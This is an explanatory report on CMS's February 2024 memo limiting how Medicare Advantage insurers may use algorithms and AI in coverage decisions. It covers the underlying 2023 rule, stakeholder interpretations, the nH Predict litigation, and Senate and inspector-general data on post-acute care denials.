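# The February 2024 Medicare memo on algorithms and AI in Medicare Advantage coverage decisions

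## What the memo says and the rules it explains

Medicare is the United States government's health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can get their benefits through the government-run Traditional Medicare or through a Medicare Advantage (MA) plan, which a private insurer runs under contract with the government. On February 6, 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, sent these insurers a memo about how they decide what care to cover. The memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024), answers 14 questions. In its answer to question 2, on algorithms and artificial intelligence, CMS wrote that software may assist with a coverage decision, but the insurer must base the decision on the individual patient's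 circumstances.

CMS presented the memo as a clarification of rules already in force. It had issued the underlying regulation (the 2023 rule) on April 5, 2023, and the new provisions applied to coverage from January 1, 2024. The memo's answer on AI is hard to follow without knowing that rule and how the government pays Medicare Advantage insurers.

### Fixed payments and medical necessity

An MA insurer receives a fixed sum for each member, however much care the member needs. Ziegler (2026) explains in *AI-Generated Denials*, a law review note, that an insurer that approves nothing in a given month keeps the whole payment as profit, while one that covers a lot of expensive care loses money. Congress wanted something like this incentive because Medicare had been paying doctors for each service, which gave them a reason to order too many. A fixed payment gave insurers a reason to check whether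 services were needed, but it also gives them a reason to refuse care that a patient needs. By 2024, MA plans had 32.8 million members, 54 percent of the eligible Medicare population.

The usual reason for refusing coverage is that a service is not medically necessary. Medicare does not pay for services that are "not reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury", and Ziegler notes that neither Congress nor the health department has ever adopted a binding definition of that phrase. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer judges each case first, often through prior authorization, which requires the insurer to approve a service before the patient gets it. Traditional Medicare generally does not require prior authorization.

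In April 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, CMS's parent department, estimated that 13 percent of the prior authorization requests that MA insurers had denied met Medicare's coverage rules, so traditional Medicare would probably have paid for that care. The figure does not measure the effect of software, since the inspector general traced part of the problem to errors in manual review.

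### The 2023 rule

The relevant rules are paragraphs (b) and (c) of section 422.101 in title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Paragraph (b) requires MA insurers to follow Traditional Medicare's coverage criteria, which come from Medicare statutes and regulations, CMS's national decisions about particular services, and the decisions of the regional contractors that handle Traditional Medicare claims. An insurer may offer extra benefits, but it may not cover less than Traditional Medicare does.

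Under paragraph (c) an insurer must base a medical necessity decision on all of the following:

1. the coverage criteria that paragraphs (b) and (c) allow, and no others;
2. whether the service is reasonable and necessary under the Medicare statute;
3. the patient's medical history (such as diagnoses, conditions and functional status), the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes;
4. where appropriate, the involvement of the insurer's medical director.

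The list was unchanged on July 9, 2026 in eCFR's *Benefits and Beneficiary Protections*, the government's online text of the regulations. Before 2023, CMS had long given insurers much the same instructions in its managed care manual. The rule turned them into regulation with a tighter limit on criteria. The third item matters most for software because it requires the insurer to consult the individual patient's record.

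Insurers may write their own coverage criteria only where Traditional Medicare's are not "fully established". The regulation lists three such situations. In the first, Medicare has no applicable criteria. In the second, a national or local coverage decision explicitly allows coverage beyond the uses it lists. In the third, a general provision needs further criteria to be applied consistently, and the insurer must also show that the clinical benefits of the criteria it adds are highly likely to outweigh any harm, including harm from delayed care.

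Even then, current evidence in widely used treatment guidelines or clinical literature must support the criteria, and the insurer must publish them with a summary of the evidence, its sources and the reasoning. CMS gives a hypothetical example in the memo of MRI scans with gadolinium, a contrast agent. An insurer might refuse to cover the contrast for patients with a known hypersensitivity unless they first receive suitable pretreatment. It would have to publicly weigh the reactions avoided against the diagnoses missed or delayed, and it could not extend the restriction to everyone whose doctor orders an MRI.

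The rule considerably narrowed insurers' discretion. Before it, some insurers may have thought CMS let them deny one service and steer the patient to a cheaper one that they considered clinically appropriate. CMS rejected that reading in the preamble, the explanation published with the rule in the Federal Register (2023). In CMS's example, a hospital patient's doctor orders care in a skilled nursing facility because the patient needs daily skilled nursing in an institution. The insurer cannot send that patient home with visiting nurses instead, unless the patient fails Medicare's criteria for the facility.

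The preamble also contains CMS's first answer on algorithms under the new rule. Some commenters had asked the agency to ban commercial products such as InterQual and MCG, which package clinical criteria into tools for reviewing requests. Others wanted to keep them. CMS declined to ban the products but prohibited using them "in isolation", without complying with the rest of the rule. It wrote that insurers must base decisions on the specific individual's circumstances, "as opposed to using an algorithm or software that doesn't account for" them. Insurers also could not claim that a vendor's product was a trade secret. To apply a tool's criteria, an insurer had to understand the evidence behind them and make both the criteria and the evidence public.

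So the memo's central principle had already been in print for ten months. The law firm DLA Piper wrote in *CMS issues FAQ to Medicare Advantage organizations on new utilization management requirements* (2024) that much of the memo repeats earlier CMS guidance. On AI, the memo's main contribution was to apply that principle to particular decisions, such as ending a stay in a nursing facility.

### What prompted the memo

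CMS said it wrote the memo because it had received questions, since issuing the rule, about how the new provisions would apply. In March 2023, the health news outlet STAT had begun a four-part investigation by Casey Ross and Bob Herman into insurers' use of algorithms to cut off care for older patients, and lawsuits against insurers followed. A second law firm's note, Manatt's *CMS Weighs in on the Use of Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, describes the memo as "apparently in light of recent litigation". This is an inference from timing, as the memo does not refer to any lawsuit.

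Members of Congress had also been pressing CMS, which Reed Smith (2024), another law firm, described as background to the memo. On November 3, 2023, a group of House Democrats led by Judy Chu of California and Jerrold Nadler of New York wrote to CMS (Fierce Healthcare counted 30 signatories, Common Dreams 32). They objected that software from firms such as naviHealth, myNexus and CareCentrix was leading to restrictive decisions and repeated denials. They wrote that, short of a ban on the tools, "it is unclear how CMS is monitoring and evaluating" the plans' use of them. Insurers have responded to such criticism by saying that the tools guide decisions about care and do not dictate denials.

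The signatories mainly wanted information. They asked CMS to make plans report prior authorization data, with reasons for denial, and attest that their guidelines were no more restrictive than Traditional Medicare's. According to the American Hospital Association's summary, AHA (2023), they also asked CMS to compare the guidance that the tools generate with plans' actual decisions, and to find out whether the software corrects itself when an appeal reverses a denial. Little of this appears in the memo. CMS promised audits of the new coverage rules, but it set no reporting duty for AI and did not address self-correction.

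### The answer on algorithms and AI

CMS began its answer to question 2 by defining its terms. "Algorithm" can mean a flow chart of if-then steps (if the patient has a certain diagnosis, the patient should be able to receive a certain test) or a predictive algorithm, such as one that estimates the likelihood of a future hospital admission. For artificial intelligence, CMS used the statutory definition in 15 U.S.C. 9401(3), which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, for objectives set by humans.

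A footnote also cites Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. The revocation doesn't affect the memo's definition of AI, which rests on an act of Congress. The definition makes little difference anyway, because CMS distinguishes flow charts, predictions and AI but holds them all to the same coverage rules, so an insurer gains nothing by arguing that its product is only a checklist.

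CMS then allows insurers to use algorithms and other software to "assist" with coverage decisions, but each insurer must make sure its tool complies with every rule that governs those decisions. Under the first limit, which CMS drew from paragraph (c), an algorithm does not comply if it determines coverage from "a larger data set instead of" the patient's own history, the doctor's recommendations or the notes on the case.

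With the word "instead", CMS ruled out using earlier patients' records in place of the record of the person whose care is at issue. It did not object to drawing on those earlier records, as any model that makes predictions about patients does. The memo therefore rules out a tool that never looks at the patient's file. It gives less guidance on a tool that takes in a few of the patient's details, such as age and diagnosis, and returns the typical outcome for similar people.

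CMS's main example is post-acute care, which people receive after a hospital stay, for instance in a skilled nursing facility or from a home health agency. Software may help providers or plans predict how long a patient will need this care, but an insurer may not end it based on "that prediction alone". The insurer may end coverage on medical necessity grounds only if the patient no longer meets the level-of-care requirements when the services stop. According to CMS, the only way to determine this is to reassess the individual patient, and the insurer must do so before it issues the notice of termination.

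The memo allows insurers to use predictive tools in post-acute care but bars them from ending care on a prediction alone. Suppose a tool predicts a 17-day stay for a woman recovering from a broken hip. Her insurer may use the number to plan her discharge or to schedule a review of her progress around day 15. It may not send a termination notice just because day 17 is approaching. Someone has to look at her condition first, and if she still needs daily skilled care, coverage continues despite the prediction.

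CMS also says that an insurer cannot deny a hospital admission, or downgrade it to an observation stay, on the basis of an algorithm or AI alone. In an observation stay, the patient lies in a hospital bed but counts as an outpatient. The insurer must compare the patient's circumstances with the permissible criteria. Under one criterion described in Question 8, an MA insurer must cover an inpatient admission when the admitting physician expects, based on complex medical factors in the record, that the patient will need hospital care that crosses two midnights. The insurer may ask whether that expectation was reasonable, and should defer to the physician if it was. The actual length of the stay is irrelevant. A software forecast of a short stay might prompt an insurer to examine the record more closely, but under this criterion it could hardly justify a denial by itself.

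An insurer may deny basic benefits only on criteria that the regulation allows, or on other expressly permitted grounds such as a provider being outside the plan's network. CMS therefore concluded that a tool "should only be used to ensure fidelity with the posted internal coverage criteria". Published criteria are static, so an insurer may not use AI to shift them over time, and it may not let a predictive algorithm apply internal criteria that it has never made public. For example, a model trained on past cases might predict that people who live with a relative will go home sooner. If the insurer cut coverage short on that basis, it would be using living with a relative as a coverage criterion that nobody had published or supported with evidence.

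Other answers in the memo make such hidden criteria harder to defend. The insurer must post its criteria on a website open to everyone, without a paywall. If it points to a third party's criteria, it must also describe and cite the primary literature behind them.

This passage is in some tension with the one on post-acute care. CMS had just allowed plans to use length-of-stay predictions, which do not check whether anyone followed published criteria. The two passages are consistent if "only" applies to the step where the insurer tests a request against criteria, and forecasting for planning is a separate activity. That reading is sensible, but CMS did not state it.

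At the end of the answer, CMS wrote that it was concerned that algorithms and many new AI technologies can make bias worse. It reminded insurers of Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in certain health programmes. CMS wrote that insurers "should" ensure, before using a tool, that it neither perpetuates existing bias nor introduces new bias, but it did not prescribe a test or ask for a record of the result. CMS later left language on this point out of its final rule for 2026. The omission did not change Section 1557 itself, but CTeL, the Center for Telehealth & e-Health Law, regretted it and had wanted the agency to state explicitly that anti-discrimination law covers AI in these plans.

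### Appeals and human review

Two further answers bear on AI, although neither question mentions it. In question 7, on post-acute care, CMS repeated that insurers cannot end coverage based only on a predicted length of stay. It added that patients can use a fast-track process to appeal a decision to end care in a skilled nursing facility, in a comprehensive outpatient rehabilitation facility or from a home health agency. In that appeal, the insurer has the burden of proving that ending coverage is correct. It must also explain, specifically and in detail, why the services are no longer reasonable and necessary or no longer covered, and include the criteria it applied. An insurer with only a predicted discharge date would have little to put in that explanation, but it has to provide one only if the patient appeals.

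Question 9 is about insurers' reviews of claims after the care has taken place. CMS had heard that some insurers called these "payment" reviews and said the rules on coverage decisions didn't apply to them. CMS disagreed, because refusing to pay, in whole or in part, is a coverage decision. If the insurer expects to refuse for lack of medical necessity, a physician or other appropriate health care professional must review the decision before the insurer issues it. The reviewer must have expertise in the relevant field and know Medicare's coverage criteria.

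This requirement covers full and partial refusals but not approvals, so an insurer could let software approve a request without that review. The reviewer need not be a physician, and software may have assisted at every stage before the review. The requirement is therefore somewhat weaker than Ziegler's description suggests, which says insurers must rely on their own physicians "rather than any automated system" for adverse decisions.

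CMS never defined "alone", though both the post-acute and the hospital examples depend on the word. It is unclear whether an insurer has relied on the prediction alone if a nurse or doctor looks at the file for a minute and agrees with the software. The memo sets no minimum for what a reviewer must read or write down, and CMS did not specify who should reassess a post-acute patient or whether they must do so in person. An insurer that denies care must give its specific reasons in writing, including any internal criteria it applied, but the memo does not require it to tell the patient that software played a part, so patients may not know to ask.

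## How insurers, care providers, patient advocates and lawyers read it

Articles about the memo emphasized opposite points. Reed Smith's first takeaway for its clients was that insurers may use AI when they decide what Medicare Advantage covers. In the insurance trade press, Rupe (2024) was titled *CMS: MA insurers can't use algorithms to deny care*. A sentence in the memo supports each headline, and the articles themselves differ much less. Rupe later explains that tools may support coverage decisions, and Reed Smith lists the limits.

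### "Assist" and "only"

The permissive reading depends on the word "assist", which can cover almost anything short of issuing the decision, including sorting requests, predicting a length of stay or drafting a recommendation that a nurse then accepts.

The restrictive reading rests on the next paragraph, where CMS wrote that a tool "should only be used to ensure fidelity" with posted internal criteria. Upturn (2024), an advocacy group, based its summary on that sentence and told readers that insurers should use algorithms only to ensure alignment with coverage criteria. Reed Smith, Manatt and Norton Rose Fulbright leave the sentence out of their notes and report the narrower prohibitions that follow it, chiefly that software may not shift the criteria over time. Under the restrictive reading, an insurer may use its software only to ensure fidelity with the criteria, whereas if CMS banned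 only particular practices, the insurer may use it for anything else.

Taken literally, the "only" sentence would stop an insurer from using software to check a request against Medicare's own rules, because insurers may have internal criteria only where Traditional Medicare's are incomplete. CMS is very unlikely to have meant that. It also wrote "should" here, whereas it wrote that a prediction alone "cannot" be the basis for ending care. Still, there is a good argument for Upturn's reading for denials, because an insurer can't use a tool's reason for recommending a denial if that reason is not among the permitted grounds.

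Lawyers also disagree about the sentence on larger data sets. Norton Rose Fulbright reports that algorithms "that use larger data sets to make these determinations would not comply". That reading would rule out practically every predictive model, since they all learn from other patients' data. CMS objected to using such data "instead of" the patient's own record. Reed Smith is closer to this when it says that decisions should not rest only on larger data sets, but it omits the word "assist" when it quotes CMS as allowing AI "in making coverage determinations".

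### Insurers

The insurers' side commented on a lawsuit and related rules, not on the memo itself. In November 2023 the estates of two deceased members sued UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, alleging that the companies used an algorithm, nH Predict, to override doctors' recommendations for post-acute care. According to MMIT's *CMS, Senate Seek to Crack Down on Insurer Use of AI* (2024), UnitedHealth answered that the tool is "used as a guide" and does not make coverage determinations. In *Tougher rules needed for Medicare Advantage AI, 51 lawmakers say*, the trade outlet Becker's repeated the same denial from a spokesperson for Optum, UnitedHealth's health services business.

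If UnitedHealth's description is accurate, the memo confirmed an existing practice in which people make the coverage decisions and use software only for predictions. But the plaintiffs dispute the company's account of how staff use those predictions.

Insurers' allies also argue that automation gets patients their care sooner. Better Medicare Alliance, a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, welcomed the 2023 rule on the day CMS issued it, and supported "provisions to streamline the prior authorization process" along with steps towards transparency and accountability (Better Medicare Alliance, 2023). In January 2024 CMS issued a separate rule on prior authorization and health data exchange, and the group applauded the modernization and defended prior authorization's "essential function" (Better Medicare Alliance, 2024). The group has also endorsed a bill to standardize electronic prior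 authorization, and it later said that voluntary industry commitments would reduce "unnecessary delays and denials".

The argument applies fairly easily to AI, because a request that plainly meets the criteria needn't wait for a reviewer and only refusals require professional review. Manatt develops the point furthest, listing uses such as speeding up approvals, identifying alternative treatments and levels of care, and studying which interventions work. It expects benefits for patients as well as plans. Insurers need some caution with alternative levels of care, because the memo lets them offer a patient another setting but not impose it on someone who qualifies for the one the doctor ordered.

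Ziad Obermeyer, a physician at the University of California, Berkeley who studies health algorithms, testified at a Senate Finance Committee hearing on AI in health care on February 8, 2024, two days after the memo (transcript in Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *ICYMI*, 2024). He said AI learns from records in which some well-insured people stay in nursing homes too long and vulnerable people leave too early, and that the software "encodes it as policy" instead of correcting it. But he thought a well-designed system could look at a patient's x-ray, the layout of their house and the public transport nearby, and judge whether they need to be in a nursing home better than a doctor could. The memo would let an insurer use such a system to plan care, but the insurer could use those facts to deny care only to the extent that the permitted coverage criteria make them relevant.

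### Care providers

Nursing homes could treat the memo as a partial answer to their request. Their trade association, the American Health Care Association (AHCA), had written to CMS on November 29, 2023 and met the agency on January 3, 2024, together with other post-acute care associations and the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a non-profit law organization. AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases FAQs Clarifying 2024 Medicare Advantage Final Rule* says the memo's topics "were part of the ask". It acknowledges that CMS did not prohibit AI, then quotes the passage on ending post-acute care, adding emphasis to the limit on predictions and the duty to reassess the patient.

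The association also pointed its members to answers that do not appear to concern AI. Once an insurer has authorized a stay, it may not later refuse payment for lack of medical necessity, and it may reopen the decision only for good cause. It also may not require a new authorization when a patient returns to a nursing facility after a brief interruption, which McDermott Will & Schulte's *CMS Releases Guidance on Coverage Criteria, Utilization Management and Use of AI* (2024) gives as no more than three consecutive days. These rules protect nursing homes' income and give insurers fewer occasions to run the same patient's case through their software again.

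For teaching hospitals and medical schools, AAMC's *CMS Addresses Use of AI by Medicare Advantage Plans* says that software may assist but "may not override standards related to medical necessity", which fairly summarizes CMS's position.

Hospitals focused on enforcement. The day after the memo, AHA (2024) noted that it had urged CMS to increase oversight and "conduct rigorous enforcement of the new rules", and said that specific policies needed more clarification. When CMS proposed further provisions on AI that November, AHA welcomed them as "important guardrails". It did not ask for a ban in either statement.

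The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, criticizes insurers in its principles on AI for relying on algorithms built from average or "similar patients" in a database. Norton Rose Fulbright sees the memo as in line with those principles, but the AMA's criticism goes further than the memo, which allows forecasts drawn from similar patients as an aid.

### Patient advocates and members of Congress

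Critics first pointed out that insurers already had these duties. At the February hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts asked Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, whether insurers must follow Medicare's coverage rules even when they use AI. Mello said yes, and Warren concluded that using AI does not suspend the law.

Mello was "very heartened" that CMS planned to examine denials in its audits, but she wanted the agency to define proper and improper use of algorithms. She compared the problem with electronic health records, where the government told providers to make "meaningful use" of the records and also set standards for what that meant. Warren wanted CMS to prohibit the tools in coverage decisions until it could verify that they reliably follow Medicare's rules.

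On June 25, 2024 Judy Chu and Jerrold Nadler, who had led the House letter of 2023, wrote to CMS again, this time with Warren. RISE Health's *Lawmakers urge CMS to increase oversight of AI in Medicare Advantage* counts 52 signatories from both chambers. They regarded the memo and related rules as a positive step but could not see how CMS would enforce them. They also answered the insurers' main defence directly, writing that plans must not "side-step oversight by claiming that these tools are mere 'guidance'". Their reasoning was that nobody outside the companies knew what inputs the tools used, so nobody could judge whether the output was accurate or the inputs complied with the rules. They asked CMS to:

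- specify what a prior authorization denial notice must contain;
- set up an approval process for AI tools and their inputs, and review the tools already in use;
- prohibit the tools in coverage denials until it had completed a systematic review;
- explain how it tells software that accounts for individual circumstances from software that does not, and what data it uses to do so;
- clarify when insurers may use internal coverage criteria;
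- set a minimum period before an insurer can issue a new termination notice after a Medicare contractor has reversed the last one.

CMS had already addressed internal criteria in the memo's first answer, which responded to a question worded almost the same way. The request for a minimum period addressed an issue the memo had left open. After losing an appeal, an insurer can reassess the patient, as the memo requires, and promptly send another notice, so a family may have to win repeated appeals to keep the same care. According to Akin's *Congress Urges Medicare to Monitor Use of AI in Prior Authorization* (2024), the signatories also wanted a higher burden of proof for denials that involve AI. The Hill's *Bipartisan lawmakers call for increased AI oversight in Medicare Advantage coverage decisions* reported that a CMS spokesperson said only that the agency would respond to the members.

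The Center for Medicare Advocacy asked CMS to permanently prohibit the use of AI in coverage decisions. It first made the request in February 2023, before the rule was final, and repeated it in comments on proposed rules for 2026 (Center for Medicare Advocacy, 2025). The organization accepted that AI holds some promise in health care, but not in coverage decisions. It reported that a year after the 2023 rule took effect, its staff still "regularly encounter" plans that break the rules on prior authorization, and it warned that any new duty would be meaningless without enforcement. Because the organization mostly hears from people who have trouble getting care, its experience is good evidence that violations continued but doesn't reliably indicate how common they were.

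The Center for Medicare Advocacy had not softened its view by March 2026. In its *Statement in Opposition to Using AI-Driven Tools for Medicare Beneficiary Decision-Making* (2026), it opposed a CMS plan to use AI to help people choose their coverage, and cited insurers' coverage software as a warning. It wrote that where AI had been used in Medicare, there had been "little or no transparency and no accountability".

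The Medicare Rights Center, a non-profit that counsels people on Medicare, was more willing to work within the existing approach. Commenting on the same proposals, Medicare Rights Center (2025) applauded CMS for restating that insurers are responsible for their algorithms, and wrote that insurers must not "hide behind ignorance or vendors' decision-making". It supported a proposed ban on using internal criteria to deny care automatically, without an individual decision. It asked CMS to extend the ban to near-blanket denials, because an insurer could otherwise avoid it by approving a handful of requests and refusing the rest.

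The same comments show a practical weakness in the memo's reliance on published criteria. The Medicare Rights Center found criteria under vague titles such as "Medicare Guidelines", sometimes filed among member forms. Many of the documents could not be printed, and they did not clearly separate the insurer's own criteria from Medicare's. Patients and doctors can hardly check whether software follows the criteria if they can't find them or tell whose they are.

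### What lawyers advised insurers to do

Clifford Chance's *Commercial Implications for Health Insurers in the Latest AI Guidance* (2024) has the longest list of compliance steps. The firm told insurers that they must be able to "substantiate" that AI is not the sole basis for a coverage decision. It advised them to start by listing every AI tool and algorithm in their Medicare claims work, including those that outside vendors run, and reviewing tools already in use. Insurers should determine how each tool influences claims and appeals, and whether it considers the individual patient. The firm also recommended regular checks of training data, risk assessments for bias and error, staff training, and explanations that patients can understand.

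Clifford Chance's most important recommendation is to set checkpoints where professionals review the software's suggestions, especially in complex cases or when a suggestion departs from care guidelines. CMS did not mention a human reviewer in its answer on AI. *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* (Manatt and Carey, 2024) traces the duty to have one to the separate regulation on professional review of refusals. To support the review later, an insurer would presumably need a record of what the reviewer found in the patient's file. Neither CMS nor Clifford Chance specifies what form that record should take.

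The lawyers' advice on bias is less detailed because the memo gave little guidance on it. Manatt points out that CMS did not explain how insurers should ensure that a tool is free of bias, and Carey notes that it gave no examples of practices to avoid. Reed Smith thinks insurers may have to keep monitoring a tool for bias, although CMS mentioned only a check before they start using it. Katten's *CMS Clarifies Boundaries on AI in Coverage Determination for Medicare Advantage Organizations* refers clients to two government playbooks on trustworthy AI for practical steps.

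Carey also concludes that software could play a larger part in coverage decisions about supplemental benefits, where insurers have more freedom. These benefits are extras that a plan adds to what Traditional Medicare covers, so Medicare has no coverage criteria for them. CMS expects plans to cover them when clinically appropriate.

DLA Piper gave the strongest warning, saying that insurers that broke the rules were at "high risk" of enforcement action. It expected CMS to look at whether AI was causing improper denials or moving patients to other care settings, and whether a licensed professional had taken part where the rules require one.

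The law firms broadly agree that software may not be the sole basis for a denial, but "sole" is no easier to apply than the memo's "alone". An insurer could complete every step on Clifford Chance's list and still employ reviewers who accept nearly all of the software's recommendations. The insurer could call the software a guide, while the signatories of the 2024 letter would say it was making the decisions. The remaining disputes are over how much software may contribute before it is in effect deciding, and whether CMS, or a patient who has lost coverage, can make an insurer respect that limit.

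## How much software may contribute before it is deciding

When CMS wrote that an insurer cannot end care on a prediction "alone", it probably meant that a prediction cannot be the only reason for the decision, even if a person signs it. CMS wrote about the "basis" for ending care and did not mention a human reviewer in that answer. But "alone" could also mean that software cannot act without a person.

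In the hypothetical case of the woman with a broken hip, the insurer's tool predicts a 17-day stay in a nursing facility. The memo plainly forbids the insurer from sending a notice on day 17 that ends her coverage if nobody has reassessed her. This applies even if the prediction was accurate, because under the memo only a reassessment before the notice can establish that she no longer qualifies.

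If a nurse who works for the insurer signs the notice after looking only at the prediction, the prediction is still the only basis for ending the woman's care, because the nurse knows nothing about her current condition. The memo forbids this too, even though the insurer could say that a person made the decision. An outsider might struggle to tell such a sign-off from a proper review.

The memo clearly allows an insurer to send a notice ending coverage after a real, documented reassessment. A therapist might examine the woman on day 16 and record that she walks safely with a frame and no longer needs daily skilled care. If the insurer checks those findings against Medicare's criteria and she no longer meets them, it may end coverage, even if the prediction prompted the review and was exactly right.

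It is harder to judge a case where the reviewer opens the file but sees the 17-day prediction at the top of the screen. The notes might show that the woman can climb stairs but fell last week, and the reviewer might agree with the software after reading for a minute. The reviewer considered more than the prediction, but it may still have determined the decision. CMS did not say whether reading recent notes counts as reassessing a patient, or how heavily a reviewer may rely on a prediction.

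One reasonable test is whether the written reasons would still justify ending care without the software's prediction. This would catch a nurse who signed off based only on the prediction, but not a reviewer who read ambiguous notes as showing recovery because the software had suggested it. To detect that influence, an auditor would need to look across many cases at how often reviewers depart from the prediction and whether termination notices cluster around the predicted day.

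### nH Predict

The best-documented tool of this kind is nH Predict, which belongs to naviHealth, a company that manages post-acute care for insurers. ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023) summarizes how the plaintiffs suing UnitedHealth describe it. They say the tool compares the patient's age, diagnosis, home circumstances and physical abilities with the records of 6 million other patients to predict what care the patient will need and when they will leave. They complain that its recommendations are generic and do not adjust for the patient's other circumstances.

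In 2019, before UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth, the tool projected that one woman would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, was a naviHealth client. According to her lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained records showing that a naviHealth medical director had cited the estimate two days before the denial, when asserting that she had recovered too much to meet Medicare's criteria. A doctor had therefore taken part and reached a clinical conclusion. If the same thing happened today, its legality would depend on what else the doctor had relied on and whether anyone had reassessed the patient.

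The reports about staff targets are more damaging. Ars Technica, drawing on documents that STAT obtained, reported that naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep nursing home stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1 percent, and case managers who missed it faced discipline or dismissal. One percent of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. STAT's *Denied by AI*, a summary of its series, calls it an "overall target". With an average, a case manager could let one patient stay longer but would have to shorten someone else's stay to compensate. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that each decision must rest on the patient's own circumstances, even if somebody reassesses every patient.

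NaviHealth, like its parent company UnitedHealth, denies that the algorithm decides coverage. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the algorithm helps patients and facilities plan for discharge, and that its length-of-stay predictions "are estimates only". UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it bases coverage decisions on CMS's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. Both statements could be true even if managers also judged staff by how closely stays matched the predictions. The reporting on targets covers 2022 and 2023, so it doesn't show whether the practice continued under the new rules.

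### The Senate investigation

The majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published the fullest account of the insurers' internal practices, *Refusal of Recovery*, on October 17, 2024. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns Aetna. Together these companies cover nearly 60 percent of Medicare Advantage members. The companies also gave the subcommittee figures that insurers do not have to publish, on prior authorization requests for three kinds of post-acute facility from 2019 to 2022.

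Most of these requests are for skilled nursing facilities. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy, and long-term acute care hospitals treat critically ill patients who need extended care. The table shows the percentage of requests that each insurer initially denied in 2019 and 2022.

| Insurer | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation facility | Long-term acute care hospital |
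|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4 → 12.6 | 43.6 → 71.4 | 53.7 → 83.7 |
| Humana | 7.1 → 6.3 | 55.4 → 51.3 | 57.3 → 61.4 |
| CVS | 18.8 → 19.7 | 39.3 → 48.1 | 61.7 → 72.5 |

UnitedHealthcare's increase is by far the largest. Its nursing facility denials rose from roughly 3,000 in 2019 to 34,000 in 2022. Its denial rate across all three kinds of facility rose from 8.7 to 22.7 percent, an increase of about 161 percent (the staff's figure of 172 percent doesn't match their own rates). Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all services rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent, so anyone looking only at the public figures would have missed the change.

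The staff link this rise to automation mainly through timing. UnitedHealthcare was testing new software in 2021, the year it began moving post-acute care to naviHealth, and 2022 was naviHealth's first full year in charge. But UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for nursing facilities had already tripled in 2020, before that move. Handing the work to a contractor also changes the reviewers, their instructions and the forms they use, so the effect of an algorithm is hard to isolate. Humana had used naviHealth for some post-acute care since 2017, yet it denied a slightly smaller share of nursing facility requests in 2022 than in 2019.

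The table counts refusals to admit patients, but the main allegation about nH Predict is that it cut stays short. A UnitedHealthcare presentation from January 2022 did describe a coordinator who "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. The company told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

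Humana's documents point to reviewer training as a different possible cause of rising denials. Its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54 percent between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of these hospitals and suggested ways to explain denials to doctors. The staff could not tell from the documents whether predictive technology also contributed. The year 2020 is an unusual baseline because Humana had suspended some prior authorization during the pandemic. The 2022 rate was 7 percent higher than in 2019.

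The internal documents are more informative about the software's role than the denial rates are. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and set the rest aside for staff. Committee minutes record "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate", meaning more denials. According to the minutes, the increase came from evidence against coverage that the original review had missed. The subcommittee's staff acknowledge that clinicians still made the denials, so the software changed the outcome of some cases without denying any itself. It is unclear from the minutes whether the evidence was sound and the reviews had become more accurate, or whether reviewers were simply giving more weight to whatever the software showed them, in which case patients may have lost care they were entitled to.

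CVS documents describe a tool that could only approve admissions, but configuring it still involved a choice about denials. In a test on past requests, CVS compared a setting that maximized savings with one that maximized automatic approvals. The savings setting produced a net gain of about $3.6 million on Medicare Advantage requests. The approvals setting produced a net loss of more than $400,000 because it approved more requests that CVS staff thought the company should deny. What CVS called "mistake" approvals were about ten times as common for post-acute care as for acute hospital care (5.2 against 0.5 percent). A later presentation suggested automatically approving only 2 percent of post-acute admissions, against 12.2 percent across the Medicare Advantage division. CVS did not start using the tool until May 2023, and then only for nursing facilities.

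When such a model doesn't approve a request, the patient has not lost coverage, because a person reviews the request next. But the reviewer may know that the software did not approve it. CVS told the subcommittee that its reviewers could see its tools' results, though it did not direct them to read those results or base their evaluation on them.

The staff's criticism of the memo was that CMS had told insurers to judge the individual patient, but not how to keep a predicted length of stay from influencing that judgment. The staff recommended that CMS require insurers to disclose how they use predictive technology, and require insurers' internal committees to write rules to keep it from swaying reviewers.

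### Denials and appeals since January 2024

The best data on what insurers did after the new rules took effect come from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), which examined requests from June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facilities, and *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* covers the two more expensive settings. The 19 insurers in the study had about 86 percent of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care.

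These insurers denied 12 percent of requests for nursing facility admission. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), from the health policy organization KFF, gives overall denial rates of 54 percent for inpatient rehabilitation and 65 percent for long-term care hospitals. An initial denial delayed the requested care by five or six days on average.

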